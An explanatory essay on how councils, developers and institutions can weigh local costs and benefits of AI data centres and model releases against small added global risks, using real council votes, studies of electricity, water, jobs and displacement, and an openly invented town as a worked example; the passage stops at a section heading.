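# Weighing local community interests against global risks in AI deployment decisions

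## What the decision is and what makes it hard

On 30 October 2026, the city council of Hermantown, Minnesota, voted unanimously to let Google build a 1.7-million-square-foot data centre in a rural residential area outside Duluth. Most attendees spoke against it. Councilmember John Geissler said the vote was "not about AI" but about a land use application, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

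A data centre is a building full of computers, and the developers of the most advanced AI systems need a great many computers to train their systems and run them for users. The Hermantown site would need about 500 megawatts of electricity, roughly what the homes of Minneapolis, St Paul, Duluth and Rochester use together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. To the extent that Google uses the site for AI, approval adds a little to what AI systems can do, and so to whatever good or harm they bring to people far from Hermantown.

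A deployment decision is a choice to build, release, restrict or adopt an AI system or the computing site that runs it. The local community is the people directly affected, either because they live near the site or because an institution uses the system to serve them. A diffuse global risk is a small added chance of harm to each of very many people around the world. The harm could range from a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks to a catastrophe that kills millions. Local people face that risk too, but no more than anyone else does.

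The local community can include people who live outside the city limits. In August 2026 the council of Salix, Iowa, voted 3–2 against a one-year pause on data centres, with about 900 acres of newly annexed farmland at stake. The Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska owns land a few miles away but has no vote in Salix. Tribal council member Keely Bassette Purscell told the meeting, "Whatever you guys do will affect us" (Iowa Public Radio, *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium*, 2026).

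*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of risk used in product safety standards, which is the probability and severity of harm to people. (The general management standard is broader and covers any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.) Under the safety definition, a very unlikely harm can still be a large risk if it is severe enough, so anyone deciding about a data centre might have to consider catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues count both the acceptance of risk and the decision to deploy among the field's unsolved problems.

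### Three kinds of decision

Town councils have a say in where computing facilities are built. The local burdens are mostly physical. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a technical review, lists competition with households and farms for electricity, water and land, along with noise, traffic and pollution, and a worry in some regions that the sites bring few permanent jobs for the public money they receive. In return, a town mainly gets tax revenue. In Farmington, Minnesota, a developer promised up to 300 permanent jobs and an extra $16 million in property taxes from a project that would more than double the city's water use of 2.14 million gallons a day, according to CBS News' *Farmington residents push back against massive data center*. A large site can also raise peak demand and change planning across a whole power system, so local and system-wide effects occur together, according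 to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

Releasing a model is the developer's decision. In a closed release, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets users reach it through a service. In a release with open weights, it publishes the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and nobody can take it back. With staged access, the developer releases the system to selected users first and widens access later.

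Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent case of staged access. Anthropic, the AI company that built it, found it exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a small group including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could test their own products before attackers had anything similar (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

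The hospital, state agency or water company that would use a system decides whether to adopt it. But it can adopt only what a developer makes available, so a cautious release can also harm local institutions. That same June, Anthropic invited states and other government agencies into a cyber-defence group of at most 100 members and offered $100,000 in credits, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Becker's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* reports a complaint from Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, that healthcare seemed to be missing from the early partner list. He said hospitals rely heavily on old software and outside vendors, and their margins are too thin to pay for advanced security tools.

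### Four patterns of gain and harm

Giving a hospital access to Mythos can bring **local gain with global risk**. Its patients get a safer hospital, while everybody bears some added chance that the model leaks. Health-ISAC, a body that circulates warnings about cyberattacks in the health sector, has raised this worry about widening access too soon. In TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, it cites the example of Cobalt Strike, a program that simulates break-ins so that defenders can prepare for them. Criminals have abused it since 2012, including against hospitals, and a joint effort to seize the malicious domains made real headway only in 2023. A data centre that pays its town well but also supplies computing for dangerous systems presents the same trade-off.

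**Local harm with global gain** is the reverse. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes disputes over cooling water in Santiago de Chile, where the region is short of water, and housing delays in parts of London where data centres compete for capacity on the electricity grid. People all over the world use the services these data centres provide, and their gain matters morally too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They cite the Chamberlen family of London, who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations while mothers and babies died for lack of them. Their argument is about who should share in the benefits, and it does not establish that any particular town must give up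 its water to provide them.

Opponents of a proposed data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, saw **local harm with global risk**. City councillor Mimi Panitch feared that the city would become a "sacrifice zone" and thought that AI was growing too fast for serious discussion of its safety. Holyoke banned data centres outright. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026) reports that, on paper, the proposed centre was small and would have had no major effect on energy prices or the local environment, so the case is an example of this combination only if the opponents were right about the facts. The wider worries that people voiced there and at similar meetings in New England were also mostly about distrust of the industry and damage to society, rather than the likelihood of catastrophe.

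The remaining pattern is **gain at both levels**. A water utility that uses Mythos to repair its software protects its own customers, and also protects others if they rely on the same code. Anthropic says its early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though it has an interest in the programme looking good and concedes that flaws are easier to find than to fix. But the same programme prompted Health-ISAC's warning. Whether adding a partner benefits or endangers the world depends on how the chance of a leak compares with the value of the repairs.

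Once the facts are known, it is fairly clear that a deployment should be refused if its local and global effects are both bad, and approved if both are good. The decision is hard when a local gain comes with a global risk, or a local harm with a global gain. Either answer then leaves somebody worse off than the other would, and better measurement will not remove the conflict. The body that decides also tends to consider only one side. A local council has little reason to count a risk to eight billion strangers when it collects the tax, or the benefits to distant users when its wells are running low. Many American voters want local governments to use their power to refuse. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres that voters had decided by 4 November 2026, 46 went in favour of tighter control.

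### How the local and global sides differ

Local effects are concentrated, while global ones are spread across many people. In August 2026 the council of Fredericksburg, Virginia, voted 7–0 to reject a data centre, giving up a projected $23.4 million a year in tax. Potomac Local News' *No Byte Tonight* (2026) describes the hearing, where David Boudet, whose house stood about 200 yards from the site, asked whether any council member would buy it at its current value and live there. People with that much at stake turn up. Six people spoke at the first planning hearing in July 2025, and 51 spoke at the next one that December. Local people did not all agree, and a man described as the closest homeowner sent a letter in favour. People don't sit through a meeting until after midnight over a one-in-a-billion change in their own chance of dying, even if those changes add up to something large.

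A project's burdens can also be concentrated within a town. The developer of a 1,037-acre project in Yorkville, Illinois, agreed to pay $51 million over four years, which the city said would go to the school district, the fire district, city projects and charities. The whole town shares that money, but the noise and years of construction fall on the people across the street. They were the ones who objected, according to Shaw Local's *Yorkville data center approval comes after nearly 6-hour contentious City Council meeting* (2026).

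The local effects are also more likely than a global AI catastrophe. If the building goes up, the generators will run and the tax revenue will more or less arrive. The revenue is not assured, since every figure in Fredericksburg came from city staff or the developer, and Hermantown secured a $210 million decommissioning agreement in case Google abandons the site or never finishes it. Still, a town will know within a few years roughly how accurate its forecast was. The catastrophe will very probably never happen, whatever the town decides, and if it does not, that will not show that the risk was worth taking.

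The decision is also hard because some of the people it affects are identifiable and others are statistical. Ted Barnes told the Fredericksburg council that he was 74 and had atrial fibrillation, and its members could see him as he spoke. Statistical people are the victims or beneficiaries whose number can be predicted but who cannot be named. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo let other manufacturers use without royalties. It has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States, but no one in 1959 could have listed the people it would save. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to do more for an identifiable person than for a statistical one, or whether the inclination to do so is only a habit of feeling.

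### Three tests for a decision

The **expected value** of a decision is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This puts likely and unlikely outcomes on one scale, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million counts as a loss of $5,000. A decision passes this test if it has a higher expected value than refusal.

A **win-win arrangement** leaves some affected parties better off than refusal would and none worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and a single loser is enough to rule it out. Before the Hermantown vote, Google dropped a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks, cut its plan from four buildings to three, and agreed to monitor nearby private wells. Each concession reduced somebody's loss, but resident Richard Hilton told the council that no amount of money was worth citizens losing their rights in their own city.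 If he meant that literally, no payment could have made the project a win-win.

The **potential compensation test**, which economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, is much less demanding. A decision passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Yorkville's project might well pass, but its nearest neighbours would be right to object that compensation they never receive does not help them.

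### An invented town

The town in the table does not exist. Its figures are round numbers, chosen to make the conflict easy to see.

| Illustrative figures, all per year | Who gains or bears it | Total | For each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue from the data centre | All 20,000 residents | +$30m | +$1,500 |
| Costs of living close to the site | The 3,000 nearest residents, who earn half the average income | −$12m | −$4,000 |
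| **Net local gain** | The town | **+$18m** | |
| Services, before displacement | The rest of the world | +$40m | +half a cent |
| Added 1.5-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 million people, before displacement | All 8 billion people | 12 expected deaths, or −$120m at $10m a life | 1.5-in-a-billion added chance of death |
| **Net loss to the world** | The rest of the world | **−$80m** | |

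The 3,000 nearest residents are among the 20,000, so they also receive their share of the tax revenue. The 12 deaths are an expected value (8 million multiplied by 1.5 in a million). In any actual year, there would be no deaths or, very rarely, 8 million. Counting the town's 20,000 people among the 8 billion does not visibly change the totals.

The local figures are plausible. Fredericksburg turned down $23.4 million a year, though Hermantown expects only about $3 million. The global figures can't be checked against real cases like these. An event with a yearly chance of 1.5 in a million would happen about once in 670,000 years, so nobody could test the estimate by waiting. "Before displacement" means that the table treats refusal as preventing all of the project's global effects, although the company might build somewhere else.

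## Measuring what nearby people gain and lose

The invented town's net gain of $18 million a year is the difference between its future with the data centre and its future without it. The baseline is the future without it rather than the site as it stands today, because land that a council refuses to one developer may go to another. If a data centre would pay $10 million in tax where a warehouse would have paid $4 million, it adds $6 million in tax.

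The baseline can also change without the project. In 2024, as Marciniak reports, Chile's Second Environmental Court required climate effects to be included in the assessment of a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, in the dry region around Santiago. Where a region is drying out, today's water supply overstates what residents will have during the building's life, so an assessor has to compare the site's demand with a falling supply. The ruling concerned what the assessment had to cover, not how much harm the project would have done.

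The assessor then lists the effects and counts each one once. If noise from a site lowers the price of a nearby house, the lower price already reflects the noise, so adding the two would count the same harm twice. One-off and yearly effects also need a common unit. At an interest rate of 5%, a $60,000 fall in a house's value is equivalent to a loss of about $3,000 a year.

Some effects have no market price, and putting one on them is partly a moral question. An economist can ask residents what they would pay to keep their area quiet, or what they would accept to give up that quiet. The second amount is usually larger, especially for poor households, because they have less money to pay with. Choosing between the questions means deciding whether the quiet already belongs to residents or is something they must buy from the developer. Richard Hilton plainly thought of the quiet as his when he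 told the Hermantown council that no amount of money was enough. The $12 million in the invented town is what the nearest residents would accept for living close to the site.

### Electricity bills

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how data centres affect electricity bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, conclude that data centres lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because companies may choose states where power is getting cheaper anyway. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that predicts where data centres go but affects electricity prices only through them. They chose the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state, after allowing for population and economic output. They estimate that a 10% increase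 in data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%.

The explanation is that power systems have large fixed costs. A big new customer pays part of the cost of existing lines and power stations, so everyone else pays less, as long as the system has spare capacity or can expand cheaply. The highway plan is a rather weak predictor (its F-statistic is 7.8, below the usual threshold of 10), but Watten and colleagues also ran a test designed for weak predictors, which clearly rejected a rise in rates. It is harder to rule out that highways affected power prices in some other way, for instance by influencing where factories and suburbs grew. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund. Watten and colleagues warn that future supply shortages could reverse the result.

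Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the Texas grid in 2030 with 371 announced data-centre projects, which together would need 38.9 gigawatts. In their main case, household rates rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the rise and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents when they used weather from different years. These forecasts assume that developers build everything they have announced. With only a quarter of the projects, the wholesale part of the rise was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of them.

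Both results could be right, because Watten and colleagues studied a period when most grids had spare capacity, while Zhou and colleagues modelled a grid that is running out of it. There is already some evidence of this change. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that data centres were the main cause of a record rise in what PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available in 2025/26. Watten and colleagues' data end before that period.

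A town council needs to know the effect of a single project, which is much smaller. In the Texas model, adding 5 gigawatts of demand at any of six test locations raised average wholesale prices by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, provided that lines and power stations expanded to match. If a 500-megawatt site had a tenth of that effect, a household using 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $5 more a year. It would pay roughly the same if the town refused and the company built elsewhere on the same grid. Higher bills are therefore usually a weak reason for one town to refuse a data centre, though they are a good reason for a state regulator to worry about data centres. A town on a weak part of the grid is an exception. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts at Childress in the model left more than 500 times as much demand unmet as adding it at Houston.

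The hypothetical town's count of gains and losses leaves out electricity bills because a refusal would hardly change them. Electricity tariffs can settle the separate question of who should pay for new power lines.

### Water and noise

Water use is more local, but figures for a single site's water use and operations are often unavailable, according to Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), who describe in *EJAI* a tool that helps residents examine data-centre proposals. Of the 107 documents they gathered for the tool, 77 were reports and disclosures from six technology companies. They watched ten people work through the evidence. One could not find figures for freshwater withdrawals and used another water measure instead. Another guessed that data centres could lower unemployment because "they hire a lot of people nearby".

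Developers often ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements before disclosing a project's details, so residents may not learn the expected water use, or even the company's name, until late in the process. Until the company supplies a better figure, the council should assume the site will take the most water the contract would allow, rather than counting the unknown amount as zero. It should ask about water use in the hottest weeks as well as the yearly total, since cooling can need the most water when wells are low.

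Opponents' evidence has gaps too. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) conclude that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities. They draw on a literature review and six interviews about farming, oil and gas, and waste management. This evidence can help explain how such harm comes about, but a particular town can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect. Schön and colleagues say that corporate secrecy prevents precise, generally applicable figures.

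Noise fades with distance, so an assessor has to measure it at the nearest bedrooms, at night, before construction and again once the cooling equipment is running. Generator tests need separate readings. A town-wide average is useless here because most of the town will hear nothing.

### Air pollution in Northern Virginia and Memphis

Data centres commonly keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. In Northern Virginia, one of the world's largest data-centre clusters, permits allow these generators to emit up to 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 600 tons of fine particles a year, according to *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), a study of whether AI agents can stand in for opinion polls on data-centre projects. Generators that run only for tests and emergencies should emit far less. The study divides the permitted totals by the region's data-centre electricity use to estimate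 pollution from a proposed site, so its estimate is probably much too high.

In July 2024, a transmission line fault led data centres in Northern Virginia to move about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to their backup systems. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that a similar fault in July 2026 disconnected more than 3 gigawatts, the largest such event on record. To assess the local effects, it would be useful to know how long any generators ran and who lived downwind, which an annual permit limit doesn't show.

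In Memphis, Tennessee, by contrast, the on-site generation was not just for emergencies. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in a former factory in the south-west of Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary and therefore exempt. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. That July the county gave xAI a permit for 15.

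Nobody had set up a good baseline for judging whether the turbines made the air worse. Testing for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it covered, but it was too limited to show that the air was safe. It was brief and left out ozone, which forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides, often some distance downwind. Opponents had satellite data, which researchers at the University of Tennessee used to report higher peaks of nitrogen dioxide near the site after it opened. But satellites measure the gas through a whole column of air, and peaks also vary with weather and traffic, so the data did not show how much more pollution people in Boxtown were breathing. Street-level monitoring for a year before and a year after the turbines arrived, both there and in a similar neighbourhood upwind, would have come much closer to an answer.

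On-site power can also help one group at the expense of another. In the Texas model, letting developers build gas plants beside data centres cut the rise in household rates from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Customers across the grid would benefit from the smaller increase, but people living next to the plants would be exposed to the exhaust.

### Jobs and tax revenue

The industry's best evidence on jobs comes from county-wide employment data. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites work by Yue and Zeng and by Alvarez and colleagues, who find that total private employment rises by 3.5–5% in counties that receive their first large data centre, with larger effects in construction and information jobs over five to six years. Because this measure includes all private jobs in the county, it comes closer to a net figure than a developer's forecast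 does.

An effect of 3.5% is surprisingly large. In a county with 40,000 private jobs, it would mean 1,400 jobs, while the example project in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* supports about 160 permanent local jobs, after some 1,700 temporary ones during 18 to 24 months of construction. The difference is probably partly because a data centre draws in a great deal of other business and partly because companies tend to choose counties that were about to grow anyway. The benefits also depend heavily on how dense the local economy is and whether several facilities locate there, so a small rural town cannot count on the average benefit.

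Developers' job forecasts usually come from input–output models. These start with direct jobs at the site, then add indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs in the shops and services where these workers spend their wages. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* explains that the result is a gross number. Suppose a model estimates that 160 direct jobs will lead to 400 in total. If 250 of those people would have had similar work anyway, the net gain is 150 jobs, and local residents gain fewer if commuters take some of them.

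Gross job forecasts can be large. In Brazil, the consultancy FGV Projetos estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would generate about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and sustain about 1,860 permanent ones. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the work. *Data Centers* (2026), which reports these figures, warns readers to interpret them in light of the method. It also argues that a data centre deserves credit for the jobs that its computing makes possible in other industries. Counting those jobs is reasonable in a national or global account, but the town should leave them out of its own because most will be elsewhere.

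Tax revenue is often the main local benefit, but forecasts of it vary widely. The example project pays $1.1 million a year once it is running, while Fredericksburg expected $23.4 million from the one it rejected. Part of the difference can come from tax abatements, agreements to waive some or all of a tax. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a policy paper about Georgia, cites an industry association's review of 36 states with laws authorising tax incentives for data centres. The account should include the tax the town will collect after any abatement, minus what it will spend on roads, fire cover and other services for the site. Where the state gives up sales tax instead, the town may still gain overall, but taxpayers elsewhere in the state bear the cost.

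Marciniak adds that public support should depend on additionality, meaning whether the support brings about something that would not have happened without it. If the company would have come anyway, a tax abatement gives money away. Otherwise, the abatement is part of the project's total cost, which the town can compare with the net gain.

The invented town's $30 million is what remains after abatements and the cost of services. An overlooked 60% abatement would have wiped out the $18 million net gain. The account leaves out wages on the assumption that the workers would have earned about as much elsewhere. A real town with high unemployment would have good reason to include some of those wages.

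### Dividing the account among residents

| Invented town, per year | Share of tax revenue | Costs of living close to the site | Net | Net per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 nearest residents | +$4.5m | −$12m | −$7.5m | −$2,500 |
| The other 17,000 residents | +$25.5m | none | +$25.5m | +$1,500 |
| All 20,000 residents | +$30m | −$12m | +$18m | +$900 |

The gain averages $900 per resident, but no resident gains that amount. The 3,000 who live nearest each lose $2,500, even after receiving a full share of the tax revenue, and they already earn half the average income.

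The county studies find higher average house prices after a data centre arrives, but these averages could also hide a sharp fall on the nearest streets. To detect such a fall, a researcher would have to compare sales close to the site with sales of similar houses further away, before and after the announcement. Higher prices help homeowners but hurt people who rent or hope to buy.

An account should therefore group people by whether they own or rent and whether they are inside the tax boundary, as well as by distance. The Winnebago Tribe, which owns land near Salix, could bear some of a project's burdens and receive none of the town's tax revenue.

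### Hospitals that use AI

When a hospital adopts AI, the local people who gain or lose are mainly its patients. Researchers at Drexel University found that, in US hospitals, automating routine tasks was associated with 5.1% lower mortality from pneumonia. Using AI to schedule staff was associated with about 4% better compliance with treatment protocols for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2024, 65.8% of Americans lived within 30 minutes of a hospital that used AI, while about 114.6 million lived further away. Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB News, reported these results in *کاهش ۱۰ درصدی نرخ مرگومیر در بیمارستانهای مجهز به هوش مصنوعی*, a headline that announces a 10% reduction in mortality at hospitals with AI. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and it reports only an adjusted association.

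Hospitals choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do so early tend to have more money, more staff and better data systems, all of which could save lives without any AI. For example, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) shows that among hospitals using the Epic records system, larger and financially stronger ones were more likely to have AI tools that write up notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers can adjust for size and other differences they have measured, but not for unmeasured ones such as good management.

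Observational studies also disagree. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, describes a study of 70 quality measures from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals using AI had favourable trends for pneumonia deaths, as in the Drexel analysis, but unfavourable ones for compliance with sepsis treatment. AI may have different effects in different places, or the two studies may have compared different kinds of hospital.

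A staggered rollout, in which hospitals start using a system at different times, gives better evidence. Researchers compare outcomes before and after each start, and use the hospitals still waiting to check for general trends. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* used this approach to evaluate a warning system in Korea. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 9.8% of patients died in hospital under standard care and 6.7% with the system, a relative fall of about 32%, or 22% after adjustment for other differences. Treatment also seemed to start sooner after an alert, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how the system would have saved lives.

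The figure of 114.6 million people is probably out of date. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and the share using generative AI had risen from 32% to 77% in about a year. Many people may still live far from a hospital that uses AI, because AI use was geographically clustered in the 3,092 hospitals that *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* covers. But some of them live far from any hospital, and for them AI adoption is not the main problem. A fair measure of what they lack would compare how far they live from the nearest hospital with AI and from the nearest hospital of any kind.

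None of this evidence is about giving hospitals access to a restricted system such as Mythos, where the local benefit would be fewer successful cyberattacks and fewer days with computers down. A developer widening access in stages could measure that benefit. If more hospitals qualify than it can admit at once, it could choose the first group at random and compare them with those still waiting.

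## Estimating what one decision adds to global risk

An assessor has to estimate how much a decision adds to the risk of a global catastrophe from parts, because nobody can measure it by comparing groups, as researchers can with hospitals that have a new warning system and hospitals still waiting for one. The assessor describes a path from the decision to the harm, chooses a baseline, estimates how much likelier the harm becomes, and subtracts whatever would happen anyway. The result needs a range because each part could be badly wrong.

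"AI might cause a catastrophe" is too vague to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues give a smaller example that is specific enough, in which criminals with moderate resources use AI to collect small companies' email addresses, write malicious software and draft convincing messages. Because AI reduces the time and skill needed at each step, they attack more often, succeed more often and cost the companies more. In a method Ziosi and colleagues describe, Murray and colleagues split a scenario like this into events, estimate each one without AI, and use AI systems' test scores as a rough guide to how much to change the estimate. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyberattack risk. Estimates of cybercrime can start from past cases, but there are none for an AI catastrophe that kills millions.

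The invented town's added risk of 1.5 in a million a year could come from three other invented figures. The first is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 8 million people. The second is that the site would add 0.3% to the world's computing for advanced AI. The third is that each extra 1% of computing would raise the chance of the pandemic by 0.5% of its current value. The site would therefore raise the 1-in-1,000 chance by 0.15% of its value, adding 1.5 in a million.

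The last of those inputs, the effect of extra computing on risk, is the hardest to estimate. Dividing the total risk among all data centres according to their size can replace this estimate only if risk rises in exact proportion to computing. Extra computing might add almost no risk if attackers already have enough, or a great deal if it lets a developer build a system with a dangerous new ability. It could even reduce risk if defenders make better use of it than attackers.

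The result is a marginal risk, which is the risk a decision adds compared with a stated baseline. Here the baseline is a world with every other data centre but not this one.

The company may also respond to a refusal by building somewhere else. The displacement rate, d, is the share of a refused project's global effects that happens anyway for this reason. So:

Effect of refusal = (1 − d) × (effect with the project − effect without it)

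In the invented town, refusal avoids the world's whole net loss of $80 million a year only if none of the project moves.

| Displacement rate (d) | Expected deaths avoided per year | Services lost per year | Net loss to the world avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $40m | $80m |
| 0.5 | 6 | $20m | $40m |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | $4m | $8m |

The town's own gains and losses need no such correction, because the town gives up the tax revenue and avoids the noise wherever the company goes next. Using a single d for both services and risk is also a simplification. If the project moved to a country with weaker oversight, its users might notice no change while the risk rose, and d for the risk would be greater than 1.

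### Would the company build elsewhere?

In April 2026, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, two Republican state representatives in North Carolina, wrote, "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else." They suggested it could go to Virginia or overseas, according to Carolina Journal. They were worried about losing jobs and tax revenue, and about Americans' data ending up in China. But if they are right that it would be built elsewhere, a town that refuses a data centre for the sake of global safety also achieves very little.

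Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The world did not necessarily end up with $130 billion less in data centres, because the total includes projects that were only delayed and doesn't show whether companies found other sites.

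Other counts separate cancellations from delays, but they disagree. Miquel Vila, whose research launched Data Center Watch, counted 31 cancelled projects and 17 delayed ones in 2025, according to Industrial Info. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline, a research firm, had nine cancellations in its database in February 2026 and found that most troubled projects were delayed rather than cancelled. The two counts probably cover different sets of projects.

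In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) examined 46 projects that opposition had stopped or stalled since January 2024. Developers withdrew 20 before a formal vote, 14 stalled, and local authorities formally denied seven. Developers withdrew another three and returned with modified plans, and in three more cases the authority banned data centres through its zoning rules. (These add up to 47, so one project seems to be counted twice.) Offering to shrink a project does not always help. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, rejected a project 4–1 in August 2026 after the developer had offered to make it 80% smaller.

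A withdrawal is often tactical. Google pulled out of Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the deciding vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of a year. The developer of a small project in North Coventry, Pennsylvania, planned to look elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Coventry residents and leaders reject data center plan* (2026). But the next site may fail too. Peculiar, Missouri, approved a rezoning for the developer Diode Ventures in 2024, but changed its zoning code six months later to shut data centres out. In July 2026 Diode also gave up a site at Cedar Creek in East Texas after local protests, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). It is not clear that the Texas project was meant to replace the Missouri one.

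The best evidence for a high displacement rate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres through permit filings and satellite images. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that big operators hold land in several places and, if a council looks hostile, withdraw and move to a friendlier one or submit a new design. Despite many reported cancellations in the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of the year changed by about 1% for sites the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites specialist firms build and lease out.

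SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors and the industry, but their timing is a bigger problem here. A data centre that opens in late 2026 was already under construction when most of the recent refusals happened. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves expect early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so a steady forecast for 2026 cannot show whether refusals will reduce capacity in 2028.

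They also argue that many cancelled projects were speculative, with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. The Uptime Institute (2026) likewise found no investment in physical infrastructure at the sites it listed as cancelled or at risk in early 2026. Refusing a project that would never have opened prevents nothing, because the project's effect was already close to zero. This is separate from displacement, so an assessor should correct for it before applying d.

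Even a project that gets built can open years late. Oracle expected a large site in New Mexico to be ready for customers in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to have power in 2029, because of problems with permits and a gas pipeline, and organised opposition that slowed each step. If a refusal delays a 20-year project by two years, a tenth of its effects over the original 20 years never happen, so d is 0.9. A delay could matter more if the next two years are especially dangerous, for instance because safeguards are still immature.

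Scarce power makes a refused site harder to replace. Vacancy in the main North American markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 despite record construction, and customers had already leased 80.4% of the capacity being built, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas, although companies increasingly avoid the wait by generating their own power. If a town refuses a site with a good connection, the company may therefore lose several years of computing, which lowers d.

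Chips are different because a company can move them. The rating agency Moody's sees the semiconductor shortage as a more acute near-term limit than local opposition, according to Fortune (2026). If only chips are scarce, the chips meant for a refused site go to another building, the world's total computing hardly changes, and d is close to 1. A chip shortage lowers d only when power is also scarce, because the company's chips then sit idle until it finds somewhere to run them, and its rivals can't buy extra chips to make up the difference.

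Proponents of data centres sometimes argue both that projects will move elsewhere and that very few places can host them. But if viable sites are rare, a developer refused by a town that has one will have more trouble replacing it. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, told Carolina Journal that local pauses would have little practical effect because most of the places adopting them were never viable sites. He is probably right about those places. He also thinks that a pause in a town with a viable site would only delay a project or push it into the next jurisdiction.

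The displacement rate also depends on what other governments do, because each refusal leaves fewer places for the next refused project to go. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused new data centres since February, and on 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large ones, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. For one town acting alone today, d is probably nearer to 0.9 than to 0.5, and for a national ban it would be much lower. These are guesses, because no one seems to have tracked a large set of refused projects to see where the computing went.

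When a project does move, its local burdens move too. Of the 46 communities in Gutierrez's data, only two had the concentration of low-income residents at which US environmental officials start to worry about unfair burdens. Places that stop a data centre tend to be about average or slightly better off. The data do not show where the refused projects went, but if they end up in poorer places, a town that protects its own wells may be passing those burdens to people less able to refuse them.

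### Contributions too small to matter alone

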